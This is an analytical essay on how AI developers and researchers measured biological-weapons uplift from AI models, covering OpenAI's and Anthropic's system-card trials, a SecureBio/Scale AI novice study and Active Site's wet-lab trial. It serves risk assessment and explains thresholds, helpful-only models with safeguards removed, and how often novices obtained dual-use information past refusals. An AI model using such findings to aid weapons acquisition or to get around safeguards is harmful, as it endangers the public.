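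Refusals also complicate one of the three passes. On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, which raised the score to 90%. Excluding those questions instead gives about 86%, still above the threshold. Testing a helpful-only version would have made the adjustment largely unnecessary. OpenAI did use one for the more demanding tests of novel design, in which Astra stayed below all the thresholds.

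In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI separated the agent's work from the experts'. Specialists supervised Astra while it looked for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, but OpenAI did not allow them to contribute knowledge, ideas or research directions, so the resulting exploits were the agent's own work. In the seven specialists' sessions with ChatGPT agent, nobody separated what the expert supplied from what the agent did.

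By November OpenAI had something similar for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the newest models in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which have a High biological and chemical rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The biologist and blogger Stephen Turner quotes the main new tests in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In one, by Sequitur Research, Astra had to carry out several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody steered it once a run had started. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a threshold for "concerning uplift" on this test, but runs that nobody steers can give only A, not an uplift.

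For the other test, two leading experts in pandemic science used a helpful-only version and tried to draw out ideas for new threats with short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They judged the model weak at this. A strong reason to have experts imitate novices is that it keeps dangerous ideas within a small group, but it reproduces only the novice's prompts. The experts could still tell good ideas from bad ones, whereas a real novice might discard a good idea and pursue a bad one. None of the GPT-6.2 tests that Turner describes compares people with the agent to people without it.

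## Anthropic's trials from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6: search tools as part of the treatment

Anthropic compared people who had its models with people who did not, whereas OpenAI relied on question sets and expert opinion. In Anthropic's trials, published between May 2025 and February 2026, participants wrote a virology protocol, a proposal for new biological work or a plan for acquiring a weapon. People with Anthropic's strongest models generally scored about twice as high as people with the internet alone. In at least two of the trials the model came with search tools, which may account for part of the gain.

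### A plan in two days

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports the results of the planning trial mentioned in the first section. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. The control group had only the internet, another group had Opus 4, and a third had Sonnet 4. Both models had their safeguards removed. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not mention random assignment.

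The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reports uplift as a ratio, 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. The uplift for Opus 4 as a difference, T − H, was 38 percentage points. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". That judgement is reasonable given how small the groups were. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval around the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7, so the true uplift could be above 2.8×.

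ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a stricter set of safeguards, including tighter security against model theft and classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's policy requires it for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons.

The trial was only part of the case for applying ASL-3 to Opus 4. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and saw substantially more risk in some parts of the acquisition process. Opus 4 also did much better than its predecessor on two long virology tasks that it carried out alone as an agent. It scored 0.83 on one of them, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as a sign of dangerous capability. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, without having determined that the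 model had crossed the threshold that requires those protections. Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2, although the trial participants had used an early version that was probably weaker than the released one.

### PhD-level experts and a virology protocol

Anthropic's next trials used experts. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) describes a trial in which PhD-level experts had four days to write a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, under which a protocol could have up to 18 critical failures. The card's text does not give the group sizes.

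This trial concerned a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic preregistered that either an uplift above 2× or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the group with the model would count as an important signal. Opus 4.5 met neither criterion, though its uplift of 1.97× came very close to the first. Its users averaged 5.8 critical failures.

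Anthropic repeated the trial for Opus 4.6 with a three-day limit, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). The table combines the figures from both cards.

| Model | Days allowed | Score with the model | Uplift over that trial's controls | Critical failures, out of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not stated | 0.40 | 1.32× | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.82× | 8.4 |
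| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67, later given as 0.61 | 1.97× | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | not stated | 6.6 |

Across the three Opus models, scores rise and failures fall as the time allowed increases, and Anthropic names time as a possible reason for the differences. Opus 4.6 looks worse than Opus 4.5, but its trial also allowed less time. Anthropic later compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview.

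Comparing each group with its own controls partly solves this problem, since the controls had the same number of days. The published ratios imply control scores of about 0.27 in the two-day trial and 0.34 in the four-day trial. The ratio rose only slightly, from 1.82× for Opus 4 to 1.97× for Opus 4.5, while the difference in points grew by almost half, from 0.22 to 0.33. Anthropic later gave a score of 0.61 for Opus 4.5 without explanation. If the control score stayed the same, this lowers the uplift to about 1.8×, no higher than for Opus 4.

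Anthropic also changed its threshold between the two rounds. After more analysis and expert advice, it decided that the group with the model would have to average fewer than 1.8 critical failures, rather than 4.5, to cause concern. It reasoned, sensibly, that a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Opus 4.6 was well short of both thresholds, so the change did not affect the decision about that model. But it lets later models improve more before they trigger the warning, and moving a threshold after several rounds of results gives up much of the benefit of preregistering it.

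The other Opus 4.6 trial tested whether the model could bring good biologists to a world-class level. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Several experts, including former government staff, graded the reports independently. People with the model scored roughly twice as high as people with the internet alone, but the graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had preregistered that it would look for a significant difference between the groups and at least some complete successes.

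Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in this trial. If the 20 biologists include the people who used Opus 4.5, each of the three groups had only six or seven members, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference between the models.

### The tools that came with the model

In the planning trial, participants used Claude through the Claude.ai website. They could turn on extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers. They could also turn on Research, effectively a deep-research agent, which runs a series of searches and writes up what it finds. Participants could use any other software too, and Anthropic gave them no guidance or hints about tools. Anthropic did not report how many people used Research, how often they used it, or how much of its text ended up in their plans.

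The creative biology trial also gave participants Claude.ai, and Anthropic lists web search and extended thinking among Claude.ai's features. Neither card for the protocol trials names any tools available to the participants' model. All three cards mention search and research tools for "knowledge-based evaluations", but that seems to mean automated tests, so it doesn't show which tools the experts had.

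### Why nobody can divide the 38 points

In the notation of the first section, the planning trial measured T, at 63, and H, at 25. It did not measure C, the score of people who have the same model without its search tools. If C had been 55, the model without search would account for 30 of the 38 points between H and T, and its searching for 8. If C had been 35, the split would be 10 and 28. Anthropic's results are compatible with both. The treatment also included extended thinking, and separating its effect would require another group.

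The control group could read the same web pages, so the search tools mainly saved labour. The Research tool chooses the queries, reads the pages and combines them, which could greatly help someone with only two days. An attacker with six months could do much of that reading without help, so a gain that came mostly from searching might shrink over time. A gain from the model's knowledge, or from its ability to notice mistakes in a plan, would probably last longer. How far the trial's result applies to a real attempt depends partly on how much of the gain came from each source.

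The split also matters for safeguards. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data or restrict the search tool, but either measure does little good if the model gets the same information from the other source.

Anthropic describes one set of tools for both models, yet people with Sonnet 4 scored 21 points lower than people with Opus 4, so the tools alone can't explain the Opus 4 group's whole gain. But a stronger model also chooses better searches and uses what it finds better, so the 21-point gap doesn't reflect only a difference in the models' knowledge.

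Anthropic has some evidence from software that the harness can matter more than the model. It asked 18 of its technical staff to try Opus 4.5 on their own AI research. Most would rather have given up the new model than Claude Code, the company's coding harness, and Anthropic concluded that the harness contributed most to their productivity gains. This may not carry over to biology, but the experts who probed Opus 4.6 for biological risks praised its speed and literature summaries, and complained about invented citations and poor judgement about which ideas were good. These comments are consistent with search playing a large role, though a model can also summarise a lot of literature from memory.

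A third group given the model without search tools would answer the question, but Anthropic would need many more participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, a trial needs nearly 30 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, about three times as many as the planning trial had. Usage logs are cheaper but harder to interpret, because the people who run the most searches may also be the most diligent.

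The planning trial had no agent-alone arm either, so the participants' own contribution is also unknown. Opus 4's results on the long virology tasks can't substitute for that arm, because the tasks and scoring were different.

Anthropic was right to include the tools in a trial meant to inform its decision about safeguards. An attacker who got past the safeguards would have the tools too, so a trial without them would probably have understated the risk. The 38 points are a fair estimate of how much the model and tools together helped this group, but a poor estimate of how much Opus 4 knows about biology. They are also hard to compare with results from a later trial in which the tools may have changed along with the model.

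### Eight people in a laboratory

Participants in these trials all produced documents, so the trials could not show whether Claude would help someone do laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols in a real laboratory, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift.

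Anthropic's explanation is that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. If the controls already succeed at nearly everything, even an excellent assistant can't improve the results much. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way about uplift. This is clearly right, because with four people in each group and a pass-fail task, the result would be statistically significant only if everyone in one group passed and everyone in the other failed.

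Anthropic also took the result as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. This inference is weaker, because the protocols were fairly basic, and people who doubt that AI can help novices build weapons expect tacit knowledge to matter most in long, difficult procedures. Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem, since it later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

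In the same article, Anthropic compares its planning trial with a similarly designed 2023 experiment, which found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. Anthropic attributes the different result to better models, which are probably most of the explanation. But research modes like the one in the planning trial did not exist in 2023, so this comparison, too, combines the effects of the model and its tools.

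### Missing details and the case for caution

Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that Anthropic reported more about its biological tests than any other company they examined. They still thought outsiders had to take most of the results on trust. Anthropic did not publish the rubric for the planning trial, the range of possible scores or the reasoning behind the thresholds.

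Ho and Berg noticed a problem with the 5× threshold. The control group scored 25%, so a 5× uplift would require a score of 125%. If the scale ends at 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4×, and even a group that wrote perfect plans would have missed the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg guessed that this meant the gain as a share of the treatment group's score. On that definition, 0.8 is the same as 5×, so it would be just as unreachable. The 2.8× threshold, which mattered more for Opus 4, was attainable because it required a score of 70%.

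Anthropic considers some of its thresholds and results too sensitive to publish, but it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. A detailed rubric for a weapons plan could help someone write a better plan. But, as Ho and Berg point out, publishing the range of a scale poses little danger. The same is true of the size of each group and the number of searches that participants ran.

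Despite their criticism, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3. Its policy requires the stronger safeguards unless the company can show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and a small trial with an uplift of 2.53× could not show that. Anthropic adds in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that acting early let it develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them, and that it could relax them if later tests were reassuring. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate questions, but a lack of necessary ones could contribute to a catastrophe. Ho and Berg also warn that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities, but this worry applies less to Opus 4, because Anthropic used the result to justify stronger safeguards.

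The missing details matter more for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because Anthropic used those trials to help justify not adding protections. Opus 4.5 fell 0.03 short of the 2× threshold, a gap that chance could easily produce in a trial of any plausible size, and Anthropic admitted that ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like". Anthropic's best argument was that the protocols still contained several critical failures. Those failures would seriously hinder someone with three or four days and no laboratory, but a state programme could test a protocol, then find and correct its errors. No trial measured how much Claude would help with that.

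By February 2026 Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated biology tests, and Anthropic relied mainly on uplift trials and expert opinion to decide that the model was still below CBRN-4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

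## Two novice trials of 2026: working with AI models on screen and at the bench

Anthropic's planning trial had no score for the model working alone on the participants' task. A February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, had such scores for several sets of biology questions. In it, novices with AI models did far better than novices with only the internet, but often worse than the models alone. In the same month, the research group Active Site reported a randomised trial of novices doing real laboratory work, in which access to AI made no significant difference to how many people finished.

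### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between having AI and not having it from one question to the next, which helps cancel out differences in ability between people. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. Most of them did a single long coding task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

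The results on six of the eight task sets come from the same ten people. They described themselves as novices, but one person working without AI mentioned past "wet lab work" in their notes. Some participants had tested or prompted language models before, so they were probably better at using them than most novices.

| Task set | What it covers | Tasks | Time limit per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
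| Long-Form Virology | a design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |
| ABC-Bench | coding for biology, including simulated lab equipment | 3 | 5 hours |
| World-Class Biology | very rare expertise | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | hard questions from many subjects | 18 | 4 hours |
| Virology Capabilities Test | practical virology | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
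| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | general laboratory methods | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | practical research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |

Participants with AI could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models through one interface. Claude Opus 4 became available when Anthropic released it, halfway through the study. The models had their usual safeguards. Participants used Gemini 2.5 Pro the most, for about a third of all messages.

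Gemini Deep Research is the only agentic mode that Zhang and colleagues describe. Despite the hourly limit, participants used it on 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI. The interface logged every query except those to Deep Research, so the researchers asked participants to upload its reports. They did not publish separate scores for tasks with and without Deep Research. Such a split would be hard to interpret because participants chose when to use it and may have saved it for the hardest questions. The group's score is a mixture of C and T, in the notation of the first section, and is probably closer to C.

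### Four times the odds

Zhang and colleagues write that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without AI. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a large gain, although novices with AI got most questions wrong.

The score rose about fourfold on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, from 10.4% to 41.3%, and more than fivefold on the Virology Capabilities Test, from 5.1% to 27.7%. The largest gain in percentage points was on one of the coding tasks, from 16.7% to 77.8%, while both groups scored zero on another.

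AI didn't help on Long-Form Virology. Participants without it averaged 58.2% and those with it 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the searching that AI would otherwise have done. One participant without AI wrote that AI seemed less necessary here than on tasks that required looking up a lot of information.

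The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. They scored 41% against the experts' 31% on the pathogen test and 28% against 22% on the virology test, but scored lower on molecular biology, with 25% against 33%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Because of this difference in time, the novices' higher scores don't show that they matched the experts' ability.

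The finding about safeguards needs a similar correction. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information, but that percentage includes everyone whose notes did not mention a struggle, whether or not they had one. About a quarter mentioned a refusal. When the researchers ran four models alone on Long-Form Virology, two refused most or all of the requests.

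### Models that scored higher without the novice

The researchers tested the models alone on the multiple-choice sets, giving them each question without examples and, apparently, without web search. The model had to pick every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. Each score comes from a chat model answering a single prompt, so it is not quite A, the score of an agent working alone. An agent that could search and check its work might have scored higher.

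| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | −23.9 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | −18.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | +0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | +6.7 |

On the molecular biology test, the novices scored about half as high as a model working alone, apparently without internet access. The 24-point gap over 40 questions is probably too large to be due to chance.

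The size of the gap depends on which model the novices are compared with. The figures for molecular biology and LAB-Bench appear to come from the best model on each set, which the researchers could identify only after grading. The novices had to guess which model to trust. But picking a weak model can't fully explain the gap, because even the average model matched or beat the novices on most of the eight sets.

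People outscored the models most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, where the average model got 10.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. I would not put much weight on this result. The participants' score of 27.8% probably means five right answers out of 18, and a model with a true success rate of 21% would get five or more right about one time in three. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online. People who could browse may therefore have had an advantage over models that could not.

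### Why the novices fell short

Zhang and colleagues think participants did not use the models as well as they could have. But the models earned their own scores with plain prompts, so a novice could have roughly matched them by pasting in each question and copying the answer. About 80% of participants with AI asked for a direct answer at some point. Others split the question up; one asked for facts that would rule out particular options, which may have left out context the model needed. Another complained that the models had no current internet access, although Deep Research was available.

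A more likely cause is that participants overruled correct answers from the models. About 83% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when comparing answers. One participant described getting contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini on a virology question and then did outside research. Checking helps people who can judge the evidence, but these novices often couldn't. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Participants who deferred more to the models also tended to score higher, though this is only a correlation, and people may defer more on questions that are easy for models.

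Nobody has published a count of how often participants saw a right answer but submitted a wrong one. Most of the data needed for this count exist, because participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes and the interface logged their chats. The count would show how much of the loss came from participants overruling the models and how much came from never getting a good answer.

Time limits explain little on the multiple-choice sets, because copying an answer takes a minute and participants had 90 minutes. They matter more for the long tasks, where participants could make only one Deep Research request an hour. According to Scale AI's own summary, the AI group's advantage over the internet group often grew as participants spent longer on a task.

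On Long-Form Virology, differences between the two tests seriously weaken the comparison between novices and models. The models had web access and tools, but not the key paper that the novices had. The researchers ran each model ten times and scored every refusal as zero, which lowered the models' average. In one of the six parts, the novices' instructions left out a section worth 3 of the 10 grading points, so the researchers graded the novices on the other seven points and the models on all ten. The novices beat the average model on this task, but because of these differences, that result is almost no evidence of what the novices contributed.

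The multiple-choice results are more trustworthy, and they matter for risk because testing only assisted novices can understate what AI lets a beginner do. On the molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 25%, but they could have reached about 49% by copying the best model's answers. Written plans may be different, since a person can add to a draft in ways that a list of options doesn't allow.

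### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of laboratory work, in which participants could not simply copy out a model's answer. Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, and firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet-only group.

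All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. They then worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks all used harmless materials. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The percentages below were calculated from the published differences and ratios.

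| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

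None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these a larger share of the AI group succeeded. After seeing the data, they also fitted a model that pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

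The trial is therefore evidence against a large uplift, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. That 15-point gain lies well outside the measured interval, but a doubling from a very low base does not. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a sense of how large an uplift would matter. Its forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

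### Bad plans and unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), reviewed the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts for the DNA task and found that lacking the manual skill to follow good instructions was only part of the novices' problem. Before starting bench work, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to combine and by what method, and a model could in principle do all of that for them.

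Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 60 had a workable approach in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The other 31 people failed because of a bad plan, and 17 failed despite a workable one. The models had often given wrong advice.

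These numbers allow a rough estimate of what a better planning agent could have done. If it had given all 60 people a workable approach and the success rate had stayed at 41%, about 25 people would have finished the DNA task instead of 12. If it had also got the other 17 members of the group started, about 32 of 77 would have finished. That would be a big improvement, but more than half of the group would still have failed. The estimate may be too high, because the people who found a workable approach were probably more capable than the rest, or too low, because better advice during the bench work could raise the success rate.

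An agent can plan, read, choose materials and explain a failed result, but its user still has to do the handwork, keep the cells free of contamination and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. The agent also can't help with a problem that the user neither notices nor photographs, and about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

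This limit applies to a novice working alone. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both trials, notes that a novice could use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's poor bench skills would then matter little, and scores on written tasks would be a better guide to the risk. But other people might notice what the work was for, and neither trial tested this arrangement.

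### What the laboratory trial cannot show about later agents

The trial tested mid-2025 models, and participants mostly had to know when to ask for help and what to ask. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes for METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability together with people's skill in using it, and so may underestimate what the model could do in practice. An agent that keeps track of the whole project would require less of that skill. But heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, so more AI involvement might not have helped with that task.

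According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they cope better with poor prompts. A repeat of the trial would therefore likely show a larger uplift on the DNA task. These improvements are weaker evidence of a larger uplift in virus production, where 82% of the AI group failed and nobody has published a similar breakdown of the reasons. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case, or what happens when developers build further tools around a model.

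Tests of newer agents don't fill the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data, something novices struggle with. But the tasks supply data from completed experiments, and a novice with an agent would have to produce those data first.

A new trial could measure the gain from agency by adding a group with an agent to Active Site's two groups. Righetti says that most of the $1.9 million cost of Active Site's trial was fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there, though an extra group of the same size would still require about 75 more people. Trained technicians could also carry out the agent's instructions exactly as written. Their success rate would be the closest a laboratory can get to a score for the agent alone, and comparing it with the rate for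 the novices using the agent would show how much lack of skill still held the novices back.

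## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a trial with an agent-alone arm

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial that tested its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, both as an aid to biologists and as an agent working alone. Biologists who used the model wrote protocols with 4.3 critical failures on average, and the agent alone averaged 4.0. The on-screen novice trial had also tested models alone, but mostly with single prompts on multiple-choice questions. In this trial, the agent had tools and wrote the same long document as the participants, and graders scored it on the same rubric.

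The gap of 0.3 failures is far too small to show that the agent did better than the biologists, but the two averages are close enough that it is unclear what the biologists added.

### Four groups and 18 ways to fail

Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. The rubric had 96 points and 18 gates, one for each possible critical failure.

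| Group | Size | Mean critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 6 people | about 10 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview, helpful-only | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview, helpful-only, as an agent alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Participants had 16 hours. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the gates. Their average was well above that, and nobody wrote a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. All but two participants had at least four, and the agent's five protocols each had three to five. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a lot of laboratory work that experts also struggle with.

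The control group's mean appears only in a chart, and two readings of it differ. A third-party summary of the system card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives 11.6, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, gives ten. They may have read different bars, because the chart also covers the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group of 11 people. The third-party summary's figures are probably approximate, since it also gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 where Anthropic's text has 6.6.

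The rubric scores have the same problem. *Section 2*, another summary of the card, reports a range from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the agent. A different reading of the chart gives 0.37 for the controls and 0.64 for people with Mythos Preview. Depending on which control score is right, the model multiplied people's scores by about 1.7 or 2.4. These estimates fall on either side of 2×, the level above which Anthropic had treated uplift as a warning sign in the Opus 4.5 trial.

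### Checking whether people used the model badly

Anthropic ran the agent alone to see whether a harness with more tools would make up for gaps in how people used the model. For example, a participant may not think to run a particular search, or may accept the first answer and move on. If these gaps had masked a dangerous ability, the agent should have had far fewer critical failures than the participants.

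The agent still averaged 4.0, which suggests that most of the remaining failures came from the model's limits rather than clumsy use of it. This is reassuring for a developer that wants to know whether its human trial missed something large. Running a model five times is also much easier than recruiting another dozen biologists.

The result is reassuring only about this harness. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with the standard harness and 427 times faster with an experimental one. The harness may matter less for biology protocols, because the agent could not test its protocol as it could run and time a program. But Anthropic tried only one set-up, and the card gives no prompt, time limit or computing budget for the runs, so other set-ups could do better.

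### The four scores

In the notation of the first section, the assisted group fits T only loosely, because its members had the model with search and research tools rather than the full harness. With 11.6 as the control mean, the differences are:

| | Calculation | Critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uplift, T − H | 4.3 − 11.6 | −7.3 |
| The agent's lead over the controls, A − H | 4.0 − 11.6 | −7.6 |
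| The person's contribution, T − A | 4.3 − 4.0 | +0.3 |
| Assisted people's distance from the line | 4.3 − 1.8 | 2.5 |
| The agent's distance from the line | 4.0 − 1.8 | 2.2 |

Fewer failures are better, so the +0.3 puts people slightly behind the agent. If the control mean was ten, the uplift is −5.7 and the agent's lead over the control group is −6.0. The person's contribution is still +0.3, because its calculation doesn't use the control group.

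The uplift is large on either reading. Anthropic reports that the assisted group did significantly better than the controls, but says only that results were better "on average" than with Opus 4.6.

Judging by the agent runs, Mythos Preview appears able to have produced nearly all of the improvement in the protocols by itself. Without those runs, readers would naturally have concluded that the model made biologists much better at writing protocols.

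Anthropic moved the line from 4.5 to 1.8 in the card for Opus 4.6. The results here, 4.3 and 4.0, would both have been notable under the old line but are not under the new one.

To judge where the line should be, Mowshowitz reasons that if each protocol had a random number of critical failures averaging four, about 2% of protocols would have none. By the same reasoning, an average of 4.5 would leave about 1% with none, and an average of 1.8 about 17%. The new line would therefore be crossed only once roughly one protocol in six had no critical failures, which seems late for an early warning.

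But the 2% is probably too high for this model. If failures were random in this way, there would be only about a 5% chance of all five of the agent's protocols having between three and five failures. The narrow range suggests that the agent kept failing some of the same gates, in which case fifty runs might not produce one clean protocol. Mowshowitz also allows for this possibility. Anthropic could help settle this by reporting how often the same gates failed across runs, without identifying the gates. The same count for the biologists would show whether they fixed some of the agent's usual mistakes but added others, which would be hard to tell from an average of 4.3.

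### How little twelve people and five runs can establish

Two more critical failures, spread over the agent's five runs, would have raised its mean to 4.4 and put the people ahead.

A rough confidence interval gives the same impression. If five runs range from three to five failures and average 4.0, their scores must be either 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 or 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, so the standard deviation is 0.7 or 1.0. If the people varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for the difference runs from the agent doing about one failure worse than the people to doing about one and a half failures better. That range includes both a useful contribution from the biologists and a harmful one.

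More agent runs would help only up to a point, because the mean for the twelve people is itself uncertain by almost one failure in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 failures, Anthropic would need about 260 people and 260 agent runs. With the sample sizes it had, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was somewhat under two failures.

The agent looks slightly better by percentile. Anthropic reports that the agent's protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of people with the model, apparently on the 96-point rubric. In a group of twelve, the worst run beat about six people and the best beat about ten. If the agent and the people were equally good, all five runs would rank that high about 7% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the agent wrote better protocols than the typical participant, especially as the test was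 chosen after the results were known.

The five runs also used the same model and harness, and presumably the same instructions. They show how much the agent's work varies between attempts, but not how much it would change with different instructions. A clearer prompt might improve all five protocols, and a vague one from an inexperienced user might make them all worse. The twelve people, by contrast, each found their own way of working with the model.

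The best protocol came from a person and had two critical failures, while the agent's best had three. This may be luck, since people made twelve attempts and the agent made five. Averages still don't fully capture risk, because one good protocol could matter more than many mediocre ones, provided that someone could tell which one was good.

### Unequal conditions and a missing group

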